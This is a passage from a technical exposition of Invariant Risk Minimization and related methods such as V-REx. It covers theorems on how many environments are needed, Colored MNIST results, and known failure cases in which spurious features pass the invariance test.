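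Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that the penalty is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. They add that a classifier that can only rescale is a weak check, because a representation that maps every input to zero has no penalty even if the average of the target differs between environments. The training error rules out that predictor, but the paper left open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors, and later work found some that are not ruled out.

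### How many environments the theory requires

The constraint and the penalty cover only the training environments. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives conditions under which invariance across them extends to all environments. The target must be a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$, plus zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1$. The learner observes $X$, a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$. The variables in $Z_2$ may correlate with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way, but some linear function must recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

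The theorem concerns linear representations of rank $r$, which keep $r$ independent directions of the input and discard the rest. It requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments that differ enough from one another. Under these conditions, a representation of rank $r$ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments if and only if that predictor is invariant across all environments. Unlike the corresponding results for ICP, the theorem does not assume Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, and it allows for mixed-up inputs.

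With $d = 10$, the number of environments must exceed 19 for rank 1, 7 for rank 5 and 1 for rank 10. A higher-rank representation needs fewer environments but discards less, so the lower requirement helps only when there is little to discard.

Environments differ enough if they are in linear general position, a condition under which each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments with randomly drawn input covariances satisfy this condition with probability one. Real environments are not random draws, however, and may differ in only one respect.

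The theorem also sometimes requires more environments than IRM needs. In Example 1, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so it requires at least four, but the calculation above needed only two. Arjovsky and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 20 input variables, ten of them causes of the target and ten effects. For a representation of rank 10, the theorem would require more than 12 environments. They used three, and IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions of the task, including those with hidden common causes and scrambled inputs. They suspect that two environments are enough whenever only the causal representation can make the averages match in both.

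Theorem 9 covers only linear representations, but Arjovsky et al. designed IRM for nonlinear ones. They hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, but they could not state a suitable diversity condition or prove that it usually holds.

Toyota and Fukumizu later proved a result that does not require linearity. They assume that the target depends on one part of the input in the same way in every environment, and that the environments are otherwise unrestricted. The solution of the two-level problem then has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk if this dependence is continuous, the training data cover every value of that part of the input, and the representation has enough dimensions. The result also requires every representation that is invariant across the training environments to be invariant across all environments. Theorem 9 derives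 this condition for linear models, whereas Toyota and Fukumizu assume it and leave open which training environments would satisfy it. Their result applies to an exact solution of the two-level problem, not to IRMv1.

### Colored MNIST

The main test of IRM on images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits as follows.

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
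2. Flip the label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except that with probability $p$ the colour is the opposite one.

The probability $p$ is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three environments. Colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test, so a network that relies on colour does worse than chance there.

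The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. The greyscale model is an ordinary network trained on images without colour. The last row gives the theoretical limit on accuracy for a predictor that uses only shape.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Greyscale model | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

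ERM relied mostly on colour. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher, six points below the greyscale model's. IRM did not become fully invariant. For images with very high or very low scores, the probability of the label still differed between environments, probably because there were too few such images to reveal small differences.

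The benchmark suits IRM well because its designers kept the relation between shape and label constant across environments and varied the relation between colour and label. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method that matches the distribution of features given the label across environments could in principle do equally well, because the mix of digits and labels is also the same in every environment.

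Arjovsky and colleagues do not say how they chose the penalty weight for Colored MNIST. For the simulated data, they used one of the three training environments for validation. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, reused the original settings and repeated the scores in a table whose caption marks some results as "achieved via tuning on the test set". If IRM's 66.9% is one of them, it overstates what IRM can do in practice, because nobody would have data from the reversed environment in advance. Choosing the weight by accuracy on held-out training data would instead favour a weight near zero, since colour is the better predictor there.

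The penalty's weight and timing matter a great deal. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, followed the original code, using a weight of 1 for the first 100 training steps and 10,000 for the remaining 400. Krueger and colleagues found that this increase has to be timed well. If it comes too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the penalty pushes it towards a constant prediction. If it comes too late, the network has memorized the training images, so its errors and their gradients are close to zero and the penalty has little effect. An independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached more than 60% accuracy in the test environment after many attempts, but the results varied with the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed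 at 50%.

Choe and colleagues also varied the gap in $p$ between the benchmark's two training environments, keeping the average at 20%. IRMv1 did better than chance once the gap reached five percentage points, and at large gaps it came close to the greyscale model.

In another experiment, they also varied the relation between shape and label by using different rates of label noise in the two environments. IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy when the rates differed by five points. When they differed by ten points, the same as the gap for colour, accuracy fell to about 50%, and with larger differences IRMv1 relied on colour. The objective favours whichever feature varies less between the training environments, even if it is not the one the user wants.

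When Choe and colleagues removed the label noise, so that shape predicted the label perfectly, ERM reached 92.7% accuracy in the test environment and IRMv1 reached 91.0%. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well in such cases, because a predictor with no errors in any environment is already invariant. Both methods fell short of the greyscale model's 97.9%, so colour still reduced their accuracy somewhat.

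Choe and colleagues built a similar test from sentences with positive or negative sentiment. In the training data, a full stop at the end usually marked a positive sentence and an exclamation mark a negative one, and the test data reversed this pattern. ERM reached 30.4% accuracy, IRMv1 61.4%, and an ordinary model trained without the added marks 61.5%. However, they chose the settings that maximized the lowest accuracy across three test sets, including the reversed one, so this result also depends on information from the test environment.

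### Risk extrapolation

The main relative of IRM is V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced. It keeps the training error and replaces the gradient penalty with the variance of the errors across the $m$ training environments:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0$, the V-REx objective is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows, the errors across environments have to become equal. The error in the easiest environment usually cannot go any lower, so V-REx often equalizes the errors by raising it.

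Colored MNIST shows why equal errors across training environments can help. The error of any fixed predictor is linear in $p$, the probability that colour disagrees with the label, so its error in the test environment ($p = 0.9$) is eight times its error at $p = 0.2$ minus seven times its error at $p = 0.1$. For a rule that uses only colour, this gives $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. If a predictor has the same error in both training environments, it has that error in the test environment too. A method that minimizes the worst training error protects only against mixtures of the training environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, such as the $-7$ here, and so covers larger shifts in the same direction.

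V-REx reached 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test, slightly above IRM's 66.9% with the same settings. Krueger and colleagues also prove that, in a linear system with Gaussian noise, a predictor whose errors are equal under three different interventions on each input variable must have the causal coefficients. The proof assumes that the inputs include all the causes of the target and that no intervention changes how those causes produce the target. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, still considered the method's theoretical basis too weak and proposed a slightly different penalty with its own theory.

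Equal errors are the wrong goal when some environments are noisier than others. In Example 1, the rule that uses $X_1$ alone has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalizes it. The error of a rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a + b - 1)^2 + (b - 1)^2\big] + b^2,$$

which is the same in both environments only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. This rule predicts that $Y$ equals $X_2$ and has an error of 1 in both, so under a heavy penalty V-REx keeps the effect of the target and discards its cause. The table gives the outcome for each method in Example 1, assuming unlimited data and, for IRM and V-REx, a very large penalty weight.

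| Method | What has to match across environments | Result in Example 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | Mostly $X_2$ |
| ICP | Coefficients and residuals | No variable |
| IRM | Average target given the features | $X_1$ alone |
| V-REx | Average error | $X_2$ alone |

Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran risk extrapolation on the simulated tasks from the IRM paper. In one task where the noise in the target varied, risk extrapolation had a squared error of 19.2 in the weights on the target's effects, compared with 0.1 for IRM.

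V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs differs between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which some groups of digits, or some shades of a colour, were common in one training environment and rare in the other. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, they tried 340 random combinations of settings for each degree of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions.

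## Spurious features that satisfy the invariance condition

Example 1 and Colored MNIST each contain one spurious feature, and two environments are enough to reveal that it is spurious. With several spurious features, some combination of them can satisfy the exact IRM condition even with unlimited data. IRM then selects that combination because using it lowers the training error.

### A model in which the right answer is known

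Rosenfeld and colleagues study this problem in a model where three steps produce each example:

1. Draw a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise.
2. Draw $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ from one with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$.
3. Compute the input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing any information.

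The values $\eta$, $\mu_c$, $\sigma_c$ and the function $f$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. In a photograph of an animal, $z_c$ might describe the animal's outline and $z_e$ the scenery. The learner gets unlimited examples from $E$ training environments, each marked with its environment, and observes $x$ but not $z_c$ or $z_e$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the best classifier that uses only $z_c$ the optimal invariant predictor. For Gaussian features of this kind, the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's weight is twice its mean (for $y = 1$) divided by its variance. A single feature therefore satisfies IRM's condition whenever the ratio of its mean to its variance is the same in every training environment.

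### Grass and fences

A small case of the model shows how the condition can fail. Cows ($y = 1$) and camels ($y = -1$) are equally common. The model has one invariant feature, with mean $0.5y$, and two environmental features, $z_1$ for grass and $z_2$ for fences, all with variance 1. In the first country, cows tend to stand on grass and camels do not, while fences are equally common behind both, so the environmental means are $y(1, 0)$. In the second country, fences are more common behind cows and grass is equally common behind both, so the means are $y(0, 1)$.

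Neither environmental feature passes the test alone. Grass identifies 84% of animals correctly in the first country and 50% in the second. Using both as separate features also fails, because the best weights on them are $(2, 0)$ in one country and $(0, 2)$ in the other.

Their sum passes. Let $s = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which measures grass and fences together. Its mean is $y/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71y$, in both countries, and its variance is 1 in both. The log-odds of "cow" given $z_c$ and $s$ are

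$$2(0.5)\,z_c + 2(0.71)\,s = z_c + z_1 + z_2$$

in each country. One classifier is therefore optimal in both, and the representation $(z_c, s)$ meets the IRM constraint exactly. More data from the same two countries cannot change this, because $s$ behaves identically in them.

IRM picks the most accurate predictor that meets the constraint. Each rule's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the average cow from the decision boundary. That distance is 0.5 for the invariant feature alone and $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.5} \approx 0.87$ for the two features together. The table gives the resulting accuracies, including in a new country with means $y(-1, -1)$, where grass and fences are both associated with camels.

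| Features used | First country | Second country | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Sum of grass and fences alone | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 81% | 19% |

IRM chooses the last row. In the new country, the score $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ has mean $-1.5y$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{3}$, so the average animal lies 0.87 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary.

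Ordinary training (ERM) returns the same predictor as IRM. By symmetry, a linear classifier trained on equal amounts of data from the two countries must weight $z_1$ and $z_2$ equally, and the best rule with equal weights is again $z_c + z_1 + z_2$.

V-REx also returns this rule. The rule makes equally many errors in the two countries, so the variance penalty is zero whatever its weight, and its training error is lower than that of a rule using only the invariant feature. Because the distribution of $s$ is the same in both countries, both overall and given the label, $s$ satisfies all three kinds of invariance described at the start, so requiring a stricter kind would not have excluded it.

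Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that requiring one classifier to be optimal within a larger family should rule out more non-invariant predictors with fewer environments. That would not help here either, because the rule above already gives the exact probability of the label given $z_c$ and $s$, so no larger family contains a better classifier.

A third country can remove the false solution. Suppose its means are $y(1, -1)$, so that cows stand on grass and camels stand in front of fences. The mean of $s$ is then zero, and the best weight on $s$ drops from 1.41 to 0. No other mixture works either, because $az_1 + bz_2$ has mean $ay$, $by$ and $(a-b)y$ in the three countries, and these are equal only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. IRM can therefore use only the invariant feature, which gives 69% accuracy. ERM still gives grass a positive weight when it trains a linear classifier on the pooled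 data, because grass predicts "cow" on average over the three countries.

A different third country, with means $y(2, -1)$, would not have excluded the false solution. Grass is a stronger sign of a cow there than before, and fences indicate the opposite label, but the coefficients 2 and -1 still add up to 1, so $s$ has the same mean as in the other countries. The false solution remains however many countries we add, as long as each country's coefficients add up to 1.

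### The threshold for linear models

The same construction works in general. To build a false feature, look for a direction $p$ in the space of environmental features such that

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \tilde{\mu}\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same number $\tilde{\mu}$ each time. The feature $p \cdot z_e$ then has the same ratio of mean to variance everywhere, so its best weight is always $2\tilde{\mu}$. This is a system of $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. If $E$ is at most $d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, it has a solution.

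Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues covers the case where $f$ and the representation are linear, and has two parts.

- If $E \leq d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features meets the IRM constraint and has a strictly lower error than the optimal invariant predictor.
- If $E > d_e$ and the environments are not degenerate, every linear representation that meets the constraint, with a classifier other than zero, ignores the environmental features completely.

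The optimal invariant predictor therefore minimizes the IRM objective if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gave only a sufficient number of environments.

The country with means $y(2, -1)$ violates the theorem's requirement that environments not be degenerate. Its mean is $2 \cdot (1, 0) - 1 \cdot (0, 1)$, a combination of the other two means with weights that add up to 1, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also excludes certain coincidences among the variances. The example with equal variances does not meet this second condition as stated, but the direct calculation for the country with means $y(1, -1)$ shows that the conclusion still holds there. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet both conditions with probability one.

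Theorem 5.3 shows that when $E \leq d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet the constraint and still make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. It makes fewer errors in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde{\mu}$, the strength of the false feature, exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$, the strength of the invariant features, provided the classes are not too unbalanced. In the example, these strengths are 0.71 and 0.5, so the sum of grass and fences alone reaches 76% accuracy, compared with 69% for the optimal invariant predictor.

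In simulations, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew environmental means at random around a common average and computed the strength of the best spurious feature that satisfied the invariance condition as they added environments. This feature remained stronger than typical invariant features until there were roughly $d_e - \sigma_e^2 d_c$ environments. With 100 environmental features ($d_e$), 10 invariant features ($d_c$) and a variance ($\sigma_e^2$) of 1, that is about 90 environments.

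They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM on new environments of the same kind, and both failed about equally badly on environments where the environmental means had changed sign. With more than six, IRM came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Occasionally it did so with exactly six, perhaps because the false solution is then a single point that training can miss. These results agree with the theorem, but training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution until they found a penalty weight and learning rate that worked across all five runs.

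V-REx can still accept a spurious feature when variances differ between environments. Suppose the second country's environmental features have variance 4 instead of 1. The mixture $z_1 + 4z_2$ then has the same ratio of mean to variance in both countries and satisfies IRM. V-REx requires equal errors, and the error rate of a Gaussian feature depends on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. The mixture $z_1 + 2z_2$ equalizes that ratio and is right 67% of the time in both countries. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that some purely environmental predictor has the same error rate in every training environment, and that this rate is lower than the optimal invariant predictor's if the spurious feature is strong enough.

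### When the environment label passes the test

The false solutions so far depend on having too few environments, but another kind can arise with any number of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that the environment label satisfies the invariance condition. If $\Phi(X)$ is the environment label, then $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$ holds trivially.

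The environment label satisfies the invariance condition in the same way as the watermark in the previous section, and adding it to any other set of features makes that set satisfy the condition too. If each picture in the example carried a mark of its country, a classifier could rely on grass in the first country and fences in the second. It would reach 87% accuracy in both, more than any of the rules in the table, and its representation would still satisfy the condition. Adding environments does not rule out this solution if the data from each one carry a distinct mark.

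Relying on the environment lowers the error only if the environment helps to predict the label, directly or in combination with other features. It does in CMNIST+, Guo and colleagues' variant of Colored MNIST. In the first training environment 90% of the images have label 1, and in the second 10% do, so the environment alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the digit's shape. Most images with label 1 are green in the first environment and blue in the second, while most images with label 0 are red in both. A parameter $\rho$ sets how strong these tendencies are. In the test environment the labels are balanced and most images with label 1 are red.

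The table gives the accuracy in the test environment, averaged over ten runs. Guo and colleagues selected models using only data from the training environments.

| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| IRM | 58% | 51% | 49% |
| IRM with matched features given the label | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Greyscale model | 73% | 73% | 74% |

IRM's accuracy falls to chance level as the colours become more informative, although it stays well above ERM's. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to networks that learn the environment from the colour. The exact condition does not fully support this explanation, because even at $\rho = 0.9$ colour identifies the training environment only about 88% of the time. Green images occur in both environments, and 99% of them have label 1 in the first but only 10% in the second, so the exact constraint would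 reject a predictor based on colour. Weaknesses of the practical penalty therefore probably contributed to the fall as well. The exact argument applies when the input reveals its environment with near certainty, as an X-ray with a scanner's border or a hospital's stamp would.

Balancing the labels within each environment did not help, even though the environment alone then no longer predicts the label. Colour and environment together still satisfy the invariance condition, and Guo and colleagues calculate that colour still predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy in the balanced training data at $\rho = 0.9$.

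Their fix adds a second penalty, which pushes the features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The environment label fails this requirement because its value for a cow differs between the two countries. Combined with IRM, this penalty helped at $\rho = 0.8$ and $0.85$ but not at $0.9$, and without IRM it did about as badly as ERM. The second penalty would not have helped with grass and fences, because their sum has the same distribution given the label in both countries.

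### How many environments are enough

For linear models, the theorem implies that collecting enough sufficiently different environments would prevent these failures, but the number required is large. An image may have hundreds of spurious features, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct sources. In slides for a 2021 talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues say that having more environments than environmental features "seems unachievable in practice". They leave open whether the right assumptions could reduce the number to the order of $\sqrt{d_e}$ or even $\log d_e$.

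Later work has reduced it, in each case by using more information or by assuming more.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) looks for the spurious directions by comparing the average input of each class across environments, instead of solving the IRM problem. For two classes, its basic version needs one more environment than there are spurious features, as in Theorem 5.1. With $k$ classes, each new environment can reveal up to $k$ spurious directions, because each class can shift differently. If the classes do shift in different directions, the number of environments needed falls to $d_e/k$, rounded up, plus one, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious features. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101.

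*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) also drops the IRM objective. It trains a sequence of representations that match feature distributions across environments, and under its assumptions the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. Its data model resembles that of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its test environments are the training environments with the spurious means reversed.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two environments besides a base one to identify the whole causal graph (which variables cause which), but it assumes that the causal mechanisms are invertible and the same in every environment, and that the differences between environments are not arbitrary.

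Fewer environments are also needed when the learner may not mix features. If it can only keep or drop grass and fences, two countries are enough, since every set that contains either one fails the test. The false solution arises only when the learner can form the sum. IRM has to allow such mixing, because its purpose is to build variables out of pixels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives another case in which two environments are enough. Its inputs are two binary features, and for only one of them does the relation to the label change between environments. The exact condition excludes that feature, and the failures the paper finds in this setting come from IRM's practical form.

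### What "sufficient diversity" has to contain

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of causal methods in AI, Fokoué (2026) states that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features, "assuming sufficient environment diversity", and adds in parentheses that the environments should cover the possible interventions. The proof is one sentence that refers to the IRM and ICP papers. If "sufficient" just means diverse enough to exclude every false solution, the statement is true by definition and gives no guidance on what data to collect. To give that guidance, it needs conditions that someone could check or at least aim for.

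One such condition concerns direction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In one of their models, as in the grass and fences example, environments differ only in how strongly the label shifts each spurious feature. If those shifts are identical in all environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. To measure diversity, they first take the largest difference between two environments in any one spurious feature, and call it $\gamma$. They warn that a large $\gamma$ may still leave some directions unchanged, so they also use the matrix

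$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e < e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top,$$

which adds up the differences between every pair of environments. If this matrix has full rank, so that the differences cover every spurious direction, the invariant features are identifiable except in cases of exact cancellation. Full rank requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features, the same threshold as in Theorem 5.1. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more restricted way.

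In the three-country example, the means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ differ by $(1, -1)$, so the matrix $\mathcal{F}$ has rank 1 and misses the direction $(1, 1)$, the sum of grass and fences. Adding the country with mean $(2, -1)$ doubles $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 but leaves the rank at 1. Adding the country with mean $(1, -1)$ raises the rank to 2.

The differences must also be large enough to detect. In the same model, Zhou and colleagues show that the number of examples needed from each environment grows as $1/\gamma^2$, provided that the variation in the weakest direction scales with $\gamma$. Environments half as different then need four times as many examples. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. Random selection would give 20% if this test used their standard setup, which has four invariant and 16 spurious features.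 That setup has only four environments, far fewer than the full-rank condition requires, but each feature is a separate variable that the methods only have to keep or drop.

Another condition is that the environments' inputs overlap. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, also requires this for methods that select among measured variables. Strong differences between environments make spurious features easier to expose, but they also make the environment easier to predict from the input, the situation Guo and colleagues warn about. In Patel's simulations with strong differences, a test that has to predict the environment from the inputs wrongly rejected the true causes 97% to 100% of the time, against an intended 5%. The test Patel adopted instead did so 6% to 9% of the time.

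Patel also splits "sufficiently diverse" into two requirements, either of which can fail without the other. Every set of variables that includes an effect of the target must change its relation to the target in some environment, and so must every set that omits a cause. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the causes and no effects. These sets may also contain variables that are neither, so the causes are the smallest invariant set but not the only one. Grass and fences meet the first requirement, since every set that contains either of them changes its relation to the target between the two countries, but the relation between their sum and the target stays the same. Environments that are diverse enough for choosing among measured variables may therefore be too similar for learning a representation.

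For linear representations, "sufficient diversity" must therefore mean that the environments differ in every spurious direction, by enough to detect in the available data, while their inputs still overlap. Nobody can verify that they differ in every spurious direction without knowing how many spurious features there are. Environments that covered all possible changes evenly would differ in every direction, but they would also make IRM unnecessary. If two more countries with means $y(-1, 0)$ and $y(0, -1)$ joined the original two, grass and fences would not predict the label on average, and a linear classifier trained by ERM on the pooled data would give them no weight. IRM has an advantage only when the environments differ enough to expose every spurious combination but one of them still predicts the label in the pooled data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that counting environments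 in this way does not carry over to nonlinear representations.

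## Where the practical penalty and nonlinear models fall short

Even if the training environments differ in every spurious direction, IRM may still use spurious features, for three further reasons. The practical penalty tests a weaker condition than the exact one. A nonlinear representation can be invariant near the training data but not elsewhere. A large network can bring the penalty close to zero by memorizing its training examples. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, because their causes differ.

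### A penalty that checks only the scale of the predictions

Because IRMv1 uses a dummy multiplier, it compares a network only with rescaled versions of itself, while the exact condition compares it with every function of its features. Every exactly invariant predictor therefore passes IRMv1's check, but other predictors can also pass. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a predictor in a version of Colored MNIST that reduces each image to two bits.

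The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ represents the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The bit $X_2$ represents its colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$. Only $\beta$ varies between environments. The original benchmark has $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.2$ in training. Kamath and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$. Their version looks easier because shape is both the stable feature and the more accurate one.

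Consider a rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$. Under squared error, IRMv1's derivative is zero in an environment if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

The same weights have to satisfy this equation in both environments. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either $a$ or 0, which gives the rule $0.8X_1$ or the rule that always predicts zero. If $w_2$ is not zero, then

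$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}},$$

or 0.625 and $\pm 0.33$ with these numbers. Of the four rules, $0.625X_1 + 0.33X_2$ has the lowest training error, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty is heavy. ERM's weights are 0.69 on shape and 0.25 on colour. IRMv1 therefore relies on colour more than ordinary training does.

The table compares the selected rule's predictions with the average label in each training environment.

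| Shape and colour | Prediction | Average label, $\beta = 0.2$ | Average label, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Shape positive, colour negative | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The average label for a given prediction differs between the environments, so this rule violates the exact condition. The IRMv1 penalty is still zero because a single multiplier has to raise or lower both predictions together. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is too low, and in each environment the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative with respect to that multiplier.

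The next table gives half the average squared error of each rule, including in a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Rule | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | Test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give ERM's test error as 0.28, but the predictor they list has an error of 0.30.) As the penalty weight grows from zero, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the IRMv1 rule, so a heavier penalty increases the reliance on colour. This affects only the size of the predictions. Their sign follows shape under all three learned rules, so each rule classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment.

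The two extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, so $\alpha$ must be below about 0.146 or above 0.854. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, derived this range after the first version of the paper reported the solutions from numerical calculations. The original Colored MNIST benchmark uses $\alpha = 0.25$, which is outside the range, and IRMv1 finds the shape rule there. With cross-entropy, a similar failure occurs when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077. IRMv1 is therefore vulnerable in this setting when the invariant feature is very reliable, and success on Colored MNIST does not show that it will avoid this failure.

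Adding environments does not remove the false solution, because the derivative is linear in $\beta$. A rule whose derivative is zero at two values of $\beta$ has a zero derivative at all of them. New environments can only change which of the four rules has the lowest training error. The false rule has the lowest error as long as the average $\beta$ in training is below about 0.29, so a third environment with $\beta = 0.45$ would make IRMv1 choose shape.

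Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with these settings. They report that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's hyperparameters to maximise the lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, which favoured IRM, so they instead compared 100 runs per method with random hyperparameters. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test error than ERM. With the new settings, the two methods did about equally badly, and the networks with the best training objective did no better than always predicting zero. The theory predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, and this was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, especially when colour was the stable feature.

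Neither a better optimizer nor more data would help, because the false rule is the true minimum of the objective even with unlimited data. A richer classifier would help only if it is nonlinear. A linear classifier on several features allows the same predictors as a single multiplier. Given any two environments with different $\beta$, an unrestricted classifier allows only the shape rule and the zero rule. Kamath and colleagues left finding a practical algorithm for this as an open problem.

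### When an invariant predictor has a varying error

Satisfying the exact condition does not guarantee a good predictor in new environments, even if the training environments reveal every invariance correctly. In another example from the same paper, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$, and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. However, the average label given both features varies between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

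A feature gives no information about the label when it is zero. $X_1$ takes each of its values a third of the time. $X_2$ is zero with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Half the average squared error is 0.47 for the rule $0.3X_1$ and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ for the rule $0.3X_2$.

If $\theta$ is $-0.1$ in training, IRM selects $X_2$, with an error of 0.461. As $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{3}$ in a new environment, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the error rises to 0.50, the error of always predicting zero. The rule $0.3X_1$ would still have an error of 0.47. The difference is small in this example, but IRM is supposed to minimize the worst-case error, and it selects the rule for which that error is higher.

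A better optimizer, a richer classifier or more examples from the same environments would not change the choice, because $X_2$ is the better invariant feature in training. Training environments with a positive average $\theta$ would lead to $X_1$ being selected instead. Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment would also select $X_1$, but no predictor can meet that requirement if the label frequencies differ between environments.

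Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance across the training environments extends to unseen ones. If there are finitely many inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions (a strong form of smoothness) of some underlying parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify the exactly invariant predictors. Continuous variation alone does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, only the reliability of colour changes over the first quarter of the parameter's range, and only the reliability of shape changes after that. If all the training environments come from the first quarter, shape looks invariant even with infinitely many of them.

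### Representations that switch features away from the training data

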